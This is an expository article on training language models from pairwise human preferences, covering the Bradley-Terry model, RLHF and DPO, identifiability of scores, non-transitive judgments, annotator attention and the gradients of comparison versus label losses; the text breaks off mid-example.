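# Learning from pairwise human preferences: how comparisons differ from labels, and what happens when preferences change

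## What a labelled example says and what a comparison says

Learning from pairwise human preferences trains a machine-learning system on people's judgments that one output is better than another. More familiar methods use outputs that someone has marked as correct. Developers of language models rely on preferences in post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Much of post-training uses some notion of a right answer, such as a demonstration to copy or a test that a program must pass. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, says developers turn to preferences when no right answer exists, such as when they want to know which of two poems is better.

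A model gives two answers to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" Answer A is "Canberra." Answer B is "Canberra, a city founded as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne." If an annotator records that B is correct, the trainer can use B as the target output for this prompt. That record gives no information about A, which is also correct. If the annotator instead records that B is better than A, the trainer learns how the two answers rank and very little else. B might be excellent, or only less bad than A. An annotator who had to choose between "Sydney" and "Sydney, famous for its opera house" would produce the same kind of record, even though both answers are wrong.

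A *labelled example* is a prompt paired with a response to imitate, or with a class or score that the trainer takes as correct. A *comparison* is a record that, for one prompt, one response was better than another in someone's judgment; the winner is the *chosen* response and the loser the *rejected* one. A few more terms make the difference exact:

- The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable parameters.
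- The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed starting model from which training keeps the policy from straying too far.
- A *score*, or reward, $r(x,y)$ is a number meant to represent how good people find response $y$ to prompt $x$.
- The *margin* is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

### The two losses

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. For a labelled example with target response $y^*$, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

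$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})
$$

The sum appears because a language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If the policy gives answer B a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91. At 0.2 it is 1.61, and it reaches zero only at a probability of one. Over many examples, the policy with the lowest average loss reproduces the frequencies in the data. If three writers in ten answered "Canberra" and seven gave the longer answer, the best-fitting policy would answer in the same proportions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a problem with this imitation: a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold,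 but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

When the label is a score $s$ instead of a text, a common loss is the squared error $(r(x,y)-s)^2$, which pulls the predicted score $r(x,y)$ towards the specific value $s$.

A comparison supplies no such value, so the trainer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of the work on language models uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that the chosen response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$ depends only on the margin, here written $m$:

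$$
m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}
$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A margin of zero means even odds, a margin of one means that the better response wins 73% of the time, and a margin of three means 95%. Maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the scores that make the observed judgments most probable, then gives the loss for one comparison:

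$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)
$$

The loss is 0.69 when the margin between the two scores is zero, 0.31 when the margin is one in the right direction, and 1.31 when it is one in the wrong direction. Adding five points to both scores changes none of these losses, so the scores' absolute level can't be recovered from comparisons.

The logistic form is a substantive assumption about people. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of it. One, from 1955, assumes that odds multiply. If B beats A at odds of 2 to 1, and A beats a third answer C at 3 to 1, then B must beat C at 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and log-odds can add up along every such chain only if each is a difference between two scores. The same condition makes the cycle "A over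 B, B over C, C over A" exactly as probable as its reverse, so a population whose preferences tend to cycle in one direction violates the model.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, fits the model to 372 comparisons from a taste test of four variations of one product. The fitted "worths", which are the exponentials of the scores scaled to add up to one, were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Tasters never compared the third variation with the fourth, but the model predicts that the third would win about 62% of the time (0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143) ≈ 0.62). Bradley's test of fit found no evidence against the model on these data, and in his experience of food and consumer testing it usually fitted well. When it failed, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. In language-model training, by contrast, a given pair of responses may get only one judgment, so a neural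 network has to supply the scores by generalising across prompts and responses.

A comparison is itself a binary label, attached to a pair of responses, that records which of the two won. Rafailov and colleagues describe fitting scores to comparisons as binary classification, and the loss is a cross-entropy loss, as it is for a labelled example. The important difference is whether a label is attached to a single response or to a pair. Neither human opinion nor a one-bit format separates the two kinds, since a thumbs-up on a single answer has both, and a comparison can involve no taste at all, as when it records that a correct solution to a maths problem beats an incorrect one.

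It is easy to turn ratings into comparisons but harder to do the reverse. Anyone who has ratings for several responses to a prompt can make comparisons from them, and Lambert cites a dataset, UltraFeedback, that pairs highly rated responses with poorly rated ones. But someone who knows only that B beat A can't tell whether B deserved a 2 or a 5.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Scores are only a means to an end, since the trainer wants a policy that gives better responses. The older of the two usual routes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a separate reward model. A developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good demonstrations, using the cross-entropy loss, and the result becomes the reference policy. Annotators then compare pairs of responses that this model has produced. The developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to their judgments by minimising the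 comparison loss; the reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned network with an extra layer that outputs a single number. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)
$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues explain that developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and because a policy without the penalty may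 collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The policy generates text through discrete choices, so the developer cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters. The standard approach instead uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the same penalised objective. For a single prompt, with any score $r$, that objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ are as in the first line below. It is therefore largest when $\pi=\pi^*$, and the rest is rearrangement:

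$$
\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}
$$

$$
r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)
$$

$$
r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}
$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt and on no particular response, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for the chosen and the rejected response and disappears in the subtraction. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and inserting the margin into the comparison loss gives the DPO loss, written here with the terms of each policy grouped together:

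$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m_\theta), \qquad m_\theta=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]
$$

Training averages this loss over all the comparisons. The cancellation makes the method practical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt and takes a lot of computation even to estimate. The cancellation depends on the data being comparisons. If an annotator had given a single response a score of 4, the trainer would have to match $r(x,y)$ to that score, and $Z(x)$ would still be in the equation.

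At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin rises to only 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. For the policy to imply a 90% chance that the chosen response wins, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, relative to the reference policy. When responses are hundreds of tokens long, small changes at each token can produce a factor this large because they multiply.

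Despite the "direct" in its name, DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and still has a score, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, defined by the policy and the reference policy together. DPO and reinforcement learning aim at the same optimum, but reinforcement learning scores fresh responses from the policy as it changes, whereas basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, much as supervised learning does. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it matched or improved on PPO's responses in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that the paper appeared in May 2023 and that people needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made the method popular.

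### Origins

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a method for deriving a scale from pairwise judgments in 1927, long before language models. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* considers an observer who judges which of two handwriting specimens is more excellent. The observer does not always give the same verdict on the same pair, and Thurstone uses that inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens lie on the scale. The more lopsided the proportion of verdicts, the greater the distance. In his simplest case, the perceived quality of each specimen fluctuates around its own typical value, following a normal distribution with the same spread for every specimen. A specimen that wins 76% of the time then lies one standard deviation of that fluctuation above its rival. Thurstone noted that the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

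The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the logistic version in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it was named after them. Bradley traced his interest to tests of taste and smell, which have no natural measuring scale and in which assessors tire if given many samples at once. Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them has mattered little in practice.

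Preference-based reinforcement learning infers an agent's objective from qualitative feedback such as pairwise preferences. Two groups introduced it independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and either chose the clip they preferred, declared a tie or declined to compare. A network fitted scores to these choices using the Bradley-Terry loss, modified to allow a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random, while the agent trained against the scores. With 700 human comparisons, the agents performed nearly as well on most of the robotics tasks as agents that had access to the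 true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

The practical reason for collecting comparisons is that people often find them easier to give than demonstrations or scores. The argument for comparisons over demonstrations is that judging is easier than producing. A person who could not perform or program a backflip can still recognise the better attempt. A thumbs-up on a single response has the same advantage, so the argument for pairs in particular is that people compare more consistently than they score. An annotator who rates answers from 1 to 5 has to use the same standard for a 4 on every prompt, while an annotator who compares two answers doesn't need such a standard.

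Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robotics tasks. They base this on their experience running the project and publish no measurement of it. Their controlled experiment compared the two kinds of data for training a reward model, but it replaced the annotators with a program that knew the true reward, so it did not test how consistent people are. On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting the true totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of data was consistently better.

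## What pairwise judgments determine about a score

A quantity is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would fix it uniquely. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines scores fitted to comparisons as identifiable if no other set of scores implies the same probabilities for the pairs of items that people compare. A developer with too few judgments can collect more, but no number of judgments of those pairs will show which of two sets of scores is right if both imply the same probabilities.

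Adding the same number to both scores in a comparison leaves the margin unchanged, so raw scores under the Bradley-Terry model are never identifiable by this definition. This number, written $c(x)$, must be the same for every response to a prompt but can differ between prompts, so the scores for different prompts have no common zero. If a reward model gives 7 to a poem and 2 to an answer about tax, the poem is not necessarily the better response, because adding 10 to every score for the tax question would fit the judgments equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device. A neural network's scores for each prompt do have some overall level, but that level comes from the network's architecture and training procedure. The ambiguity matters when someone compares or adds up scores across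 prompts, but not when the scores only serve to choose among responses to the same prompt. In the optimal policy $\pi^*$, for example, adding $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels.

Within one set of items, statisticians set the zero by convention, for example by requiring the scores to sum to zero. This convention is enough to fix the scores only if the comparisons link all the items. The comparisons form a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that someone has compared. If a path joins every point to every other, the graph is connected, and adding up the margins along the paths places every item relative to the rest. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, adding 100 points to both C and D changes no probability, so the judgments don't determine whether C is better than A. The same problem arises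 for responses to different prompts, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

Even with a connected graph, a finite dataset may have no best-fitting scores. If A wins all of its comparisons, raising A's score always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. Ford proved in 1957 (cited by Fang and colleagues) that a finite best fit exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. A prompt with two responses and one judgment fails this condition because the winner has never lost. With such data, a developer relies on the network's shared parameters, a penalty on large scores or stopping training early to keep the score differences finite.

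### The unit of the scale

Suppose an annotator perceives the margin $m$ with an error that follows a logistic distribution with spread $s$. The better response then wins with probability $\sigma(m/s)$, and doubling both $m$ and $s$ leaves this probability unchanged. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as the special case in which $s$ equals 1. A margin of 1.10, measured in units of this assumed noise, therefore means that people choose the better response 75% of the time. The unit matters because RLHF weighs the score against a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for leaving the reference policy. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$.

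Comparisons determine the margins if the noise is fixed, but not if the developer tries to learn the noise as well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own average score and standard deviation. It proves that comparisons then determine neither the level of the averages nor the common scale of the averages and standard deviations. It solves this by adding two anchors, which are data on how likely a single response is to exceed each of two fixed quality thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the first with probability 84% and the second with probability 50%, then under normal noise its average and standard deviation must both be 1. These anchors are ordinary labels, since each applies to a single response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly proves that comparisons alone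 do not determine a learned scale. In its setting, the scale can be recovered if the developer supplies suitable margins in raw units, for example around a triangle of comparisons, and assumes that one scale holds for the whole prompt.

### When no set of scores fits

Suppose that among three responses to one prompt, A beats B in 75% of judgments and B beats C in 75%. Each margin is then $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, since the odds are 3 to 1. Margins add, so A is ahead of C by $2\ln 3$, or odds of 9 to 1, and the model predicts that A beats C in 90% of judgments. If nobody ever compares A with C, the model fits perfectly and the dataset can't show whether the 90% is right. The same is true of any dataset with only one pair of responses for each prompt.

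Now suppose that annotators do compare A with C, and A wins only 60% of the time. No scores reproduce all three percentages. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general test: scores can fit the percentages exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives $\ln 3+\ln 3-\ln 1.5=\ln 6\approx 1.79$. The majorities don't form a cycle, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, but A's margin over C is smaller than the other two margins imply.

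A trainer who fits the model anyway gets a compromise between the three win rates. The best fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. By symmetry, A's margin over B and B's margin over C have the same value, $d$. With 100 judgments per pair, A has 75 + 60 = 135 wins, so $100\,\sigma(d)+100\,\sigma(2d)=135$, which gives $d\approx 0.49$. If A and C are compared only 10 times and A wins 6, A has 75 + 6 = 81 wins, so $100\,\sigma(d)+10\,\sigma(2d)=81$ and $d\approx 0.96$.

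| Judgments of A against C | Fitted adjacent margin | Predicted share, A beats B | Predicted share, A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 72% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 62% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 55% | 60% |

People's preferences are the same in every row, and only the number of times annotators compared A with C differs. Yet the fitted margin between A and B changes by a factor of five. Ratings of single responses do not have this problem. If each response can take any score, a squared-error fit gives each one its average rating, and collecting more ratings of A makes A's average more precise without changing what it estimates.

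Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out the general case. They start from the data and don't assume that scores exist. For a given prompt, let $q_{ij}$ be the share of records in which response $i$ is the chosen one and response $j$ the rejected one. The *conditional preference distribution* is the probability that $i$ wins, given that someone compared the two:

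$$
\omega_{ij}=\frac{q_{ij}}{q_{ij}+q_{ji}}
$$

This quantity is identifiable for every pair that people compare, whatever process produced the judgments. A Bradley-Terry model can represent it exactly if and only if some positive numbers $h_i$, one for each response, satisfy

$$
\frac{q_{ij}}{q_{ji}}=\frac{h_i}{h_j}
$$

for all compared pairs, in which case $\log h_i$ serves as the score of response $i$. In the example, the ratios for A–B and B–C are both 3, so the ratio for A–C would have to be 9, and it is 1.5.

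Drawing the chosen and rejected responses independently, from distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, guarantees that the condition on $h$ holds, and the score is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$. A developer who takes the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model therefore gets data that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, even if no person has judged anything. The score measures how much likelier the strong model is to write a given response than the weak one. If the chosen response is instead made by editing the rejected one, the draws are dependent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that Bradley-Terry may not fit, though dependent draws can still satisfy the condition.

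Their next theorem explains the table above. For pairs of distinct responses, the average comparison loss equals

$$
\mathcal{L}(r)=C+\mathbb{E}_{\{i,j\}\sim\tilde P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega_{ij}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)\Big]
$$

where $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $C$ does not depend on the scores, $\tilde P$ is the frequency with which people compare each pair, taken over all prompts, and the KL divergence is between two win-or-lose outcomes with the stated probabilities. Training thus finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions come closest to the actual preferences, with each pair counting in proportion to how often people compared it. Mathematicians call this a projection. If the preferences satisfy the condition on $h$, the mismatch can be zero on every compared pair and the frequencies stop mattering once the data are plentiful. If they don't, the frequencies are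 part of the answer.

To check this, Pukdee and colleagues constructed artificial preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model but have the same projection as a set of preferences that conforms to it. As the number of judgments grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. Their root-mean-square error fell from 0.25 to 0.07 with the violating preferences and from 0.24 to 0.10 with the conforming ones. But at the largest sample, the predicted win probabilities were still wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the violating preferences, compared with 2.8 for the conforming ones.

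*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes the same dependence for language models that predict the outcome of an action. If a developer applies the comparison loss to the model's own outcome probabilities, the best-fitting probabilities depend on which candidate outcomes the judge sees and how the judge decides, as well as how often each outcome occurs. This loss is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and a constant reference policy.

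A statistician can keep the scores from depending on how often each pair was compared. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a projection that starts from win probabilities for every pair and finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds, weighting all pairs equally. In the example, this gives an adjacent margin of 0.50 whether the 60% comes from 10 judgments or 100. But the method needs a usable estimate for every pair, and equal weighting is also a choice, which makes the compromise reproducible but doesn't make any one set of scores correct.

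The misfit may be small in practice. Xing tested the loop condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, whereas sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% on average and rarely more than 3.5%. This is evidence against the Bradley-Terry model ($p=0.008$), but the best-fitting scores lose only about 0.003 bits of information per comparison, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to $p=0.06$. The items here are whole models, with votes pooled over prompts and voters, so the result may not hold for individual responses.

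### How many comparisons a score needs

If the model is correct, the remaining question is how quickly the fitted scores approach the true ones. Pukdee and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of pairs that the fitted scores order correctly. A pair keeps its order whenever the error in its margin is no larger than the margin, so pairs with wider margins can keep their order despite larger errors.

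The size of the errors depends on which comparisons people make, and Pukdee and colleagues summarise this in a *connectivity degree*, $\lambda$. Take two candidate scoring functions. Divide their average squared disagreement about margins, over the compared pairs, by the variance of the difference between their scores over the responses that matter at test time. The connectivity degree is the smallest value that this ratio can take. When it is small, two scoring functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree badly at test time. The resulting guarantee has one term for each factor:

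$$
\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|m^*|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\cdot\text{complexity}}{k^2\lambda}\right]
$$

Here $m^*$ is the true margin of a random test pair, $D$ is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with the number of judgments. For a fixed $k$, the bound allows for errors on pairs whose true margins are below $k$, and for more error when the comparisons connect the responses poorly.

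With one prompt and a free score for each response, $\lambda$ is the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is. In the A, B, C example, $\lambda$ is 3 when annotators compare all three pairs equally often, 1.71 when they compare two pairs 100 times each and the third 10 times, 1.5 when they never compare A with C and compare the other two pairs equally often, and 0 when they never compare C with anything.

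Scores can be estimated without comparing every pair. Fang and colleagues review results for $n$ items in which each pair has the same chance of being compared. All $n$ estimated scores converge to the truth together if that chance is at least of the order of $(\log n)/n$, which is also roughly where a random graph becomes connected. Ignoring a constant factor, 1,000 items would need about 7 comparisons each, or some 3,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 101 datasets in which assessors compared pieces of student work. That analysis suggested a similar number, with about 10 comparisons per piece generally enough for a reliable scale.

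Pukdee and colleagues tested their two factors on artificial data with 16 items and small neural networks. In one experiment, they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which raised the smallest margin to 0.125. This improved accuracy substantially when there were few judgments, most of all on the closest pairs, but the advantage narrowed as the number of judgments grew. In another experiment, they kept the true scores and changed how the rejected responses were chosen. Connectivity was 3.3 when every response was equally likely to be the rejected one. It fell to 0.03 when almost all rejected responses were poor and to 0.006 when almost all were good, and accuracy was low in both cases. However, choosing rejected responses to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large.

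They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all of them on comparisons from UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

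Training on SHP gives higher accuracy than training on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, even though SHP has smaller margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's better connectivity with the test comparisons. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The evidence is modest because four datasets are too few to separate connectivity from their other differences, the test preferences came from another reward model, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of a test set drawn from the same data. HH-RLHF also has larger margins and better connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF, but training on it doesn't give higher accuracy.

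### Close calls and missed differences

So far a 50–50 split has meant that two responses are about equally good. Xing argues that it can also mean that one is much better and the judges failed to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. His model of a judgment has three parts:

$$
\text{log-odds}=\eta+a\,\Delta
$$

The margin $\Delta$ is what the judge would report after taking in all the relevant information. The multiplier $a\ge 0$ is attention, or how strongly that margin influences the judge's choice. The default $\eta$ is a lean unrelated to the margin, such as a habit of picking the first answer shown. Xing presents this form as motivated by, but not strictly derived from, economic models in which gathering information takes effort and people stop when more of it isn't worth that effort.

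Choice frequencies determine only the sum $\eta+a\Delta$. If 60% of judges choose A, the log-odds are 0.41. That could reflect a margin of 0.41 with an attention of 1, a margin of 4.1 with an attention of 0.1, or a default of 0.41 with no attention. B could even be better by a full point, if attention is 0.5 and the default is 0.91. Xing proves that for any scores and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed frequencies of a whole dataset exactly. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any scores that put the majority's choice ahead in every pair will then fit, given suitable attention. The A, B, C judgments, which no Bradley-Terry model can match, fit perfectly if both adjacent margins are $\ln 3$ and judges give A against C about 18% of the attention they give the other pairs. A larger reward model or more of the same judgments would not narrow the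 possibilities.

If there are no defaults, equal attention on all pairs multiplies every margin by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Uneven attention can change the ranking. In an example of Xing's, the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and attention is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. A then beats B in 60% of judgments and C in 60%, while B beats C in 88%, so the majority favors the item with the higher true score in every pair. But with 100 judgments per pair, B has 128 wins and A has 120, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, with scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

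A developer also needs more judgments when attention is low. Suppose there is no default, attention is known, and the developer wants to tell a margin of +1 from a margin of −1 with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound is 4 judgments when attention is 1 and 325 when it is 0.1, because the information in each judgment falls with the square of attention.

Several added assumptions or kinds of data would narrow the ambiguity:

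- A developer can assume equal attention and no defaults, which is what fitting a Bradley-Terry model amounts to. Loops that fail to sum to zero refute the assumption. Loops that do sum to zero fail to confirm it, since a lean towards, say, familiar formats simply adds to the scores of the responses that have them.
- Showing each pair in both orders exposes a lean towards the first position. The lean changes sign between the orders, so averaging the two log-odds removes it. A lean towards longer or more confident answers survives.
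- Judges can get more time or better help. If an even split becomes lopsided, and the help itself did not steer the verdict, the difference had been hidden. The two results give the direction of the preference and the ratio of the two levels of attention, though not the size of the margin.
- The developer can mix in pairs whose margins are already known and estimate attention from the choices on those. Someone still has to assume that the same attention applies to the other pairs.

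Xing also recommends recording how long people take to decide, and supports this with an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars lay closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the true margin, so attention is measurable, and it varied by a factor of six between participants. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, as people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time can therefore contain information that the choice lacks, but the experiment does not show that response time can be used to distinguish a close call from a missed difference in written answers, where a judge who overlooks an error may decide quickly and confidently. Someone who rates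 one answer at a time can overlook the same error, so this part of the problem is not specific to comparisons.

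## How the gradient of a comparison differs from the gradient of a label

A developer trains a policy by making many small changes to its parameters $\theta$, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. That direction is the negative of the *gradient*, the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to each parameter. Even when a label and a comparison favour the same response, training on one can increase a parameter while training on the other decreases it, and training on the comparison can make the favoured response less probable.

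### The two gradients

For one prompt, let $g(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the direction that raises the log-probability of response $y$ fastest. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss and the DPO loss gives the directions in which training moves the parameters:

$$
-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = g(y^*), \qquad
-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big]
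$$

A gradient step on a label moves the parameters in the direction that makes one response more likely, while a step on a comparison follows that direction for the preferred response minus the one for the rejected response. The comparison step is weighted by $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, the probability the model gives to the wrong response winning, where $m_\theta$ is the model's margin in favour of the preferred response. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.05 when the margin is 3, and 0.95 when it is $-3$, so the pairs the model ranks most wrongly get the most weight. The reference policy stays fixed and affects only the weight.

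For a small step of size $\eta$ on a single example, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$
\text{label:}\quad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^*) = \eta\,\|g(y^*)\|^2
$$

$$
\text{comparison:}\quad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\big[\|g(y_w)\|^2 - g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l)\big]
$$

$$
\text{comparison:}\quad \Delta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\|g(y_w)-g(y_l)\|^2
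$$

The first and third changes cannot be negative, so a small step on a label never makes its target less probable, and a small step on a comparison never lowers the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. The second change is negative whenever $g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l)$ exceeds $\|g(y_w)\|^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar enough directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer. Both responses then lose probability, and the rejected one loses proportionally more. In a batch of labelled examples, steps on other examples can lower a target's probability, but a single comparison can lower the probability of its own chosen response.

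These effects depend on shared parameters. A softmax policy turns one number per response, its *logit* $z_y$, into the probability $e^{z_y}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. If every logit were a separate parameter, a label would raise its target's logit and lower each other response's logit in proportion to its probability. A comparison would raise the chosen logit, lower the rejected logit by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged, because the normalising sum cancels. The chosen response would therefore always become more probable. In a neural network, however, changing one weight changes the logits of many responses.

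The comparison and label losses are both convex when each logit is a separate variable. A straight line between two points on the loss surface then never runs below the surface, and any local minimum is a global one. The comparison loss is also convex in the weights of a linear score, because the margin $m$ is linear in the weights and $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is convex in $m$. In a network with several layers, weights multiply one another, and the loss is no longer convex. If the margin is the product $uv$ of two weights, the loss is 0.313 at $(1,1)$ and at $(-1,-1)$ but 0.693 halfway between them, where a convex function could be at most 0.313. Label losses are also non-convex in networks, so non-convexity does not explain the difference between the two kinds of data.

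### Three responses and one parameter

Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$ and can give three responses to a prompt: A with logit $\theta$, B with logit $0$, and C with logit $3\theta$. The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so it gives each response probability 1/3, and $\beta$ is 1. An annotator preferred A to B, and nobody has judged C.

The derivatives of the two log-probabilities are

$$
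\frac{d\log\pi_A}{d\theta}=1-\pi_A-3\pi_C, \qquad \frac{d\log\pi_B}{d\theta}=-\pi_A-3\pi_C
$$

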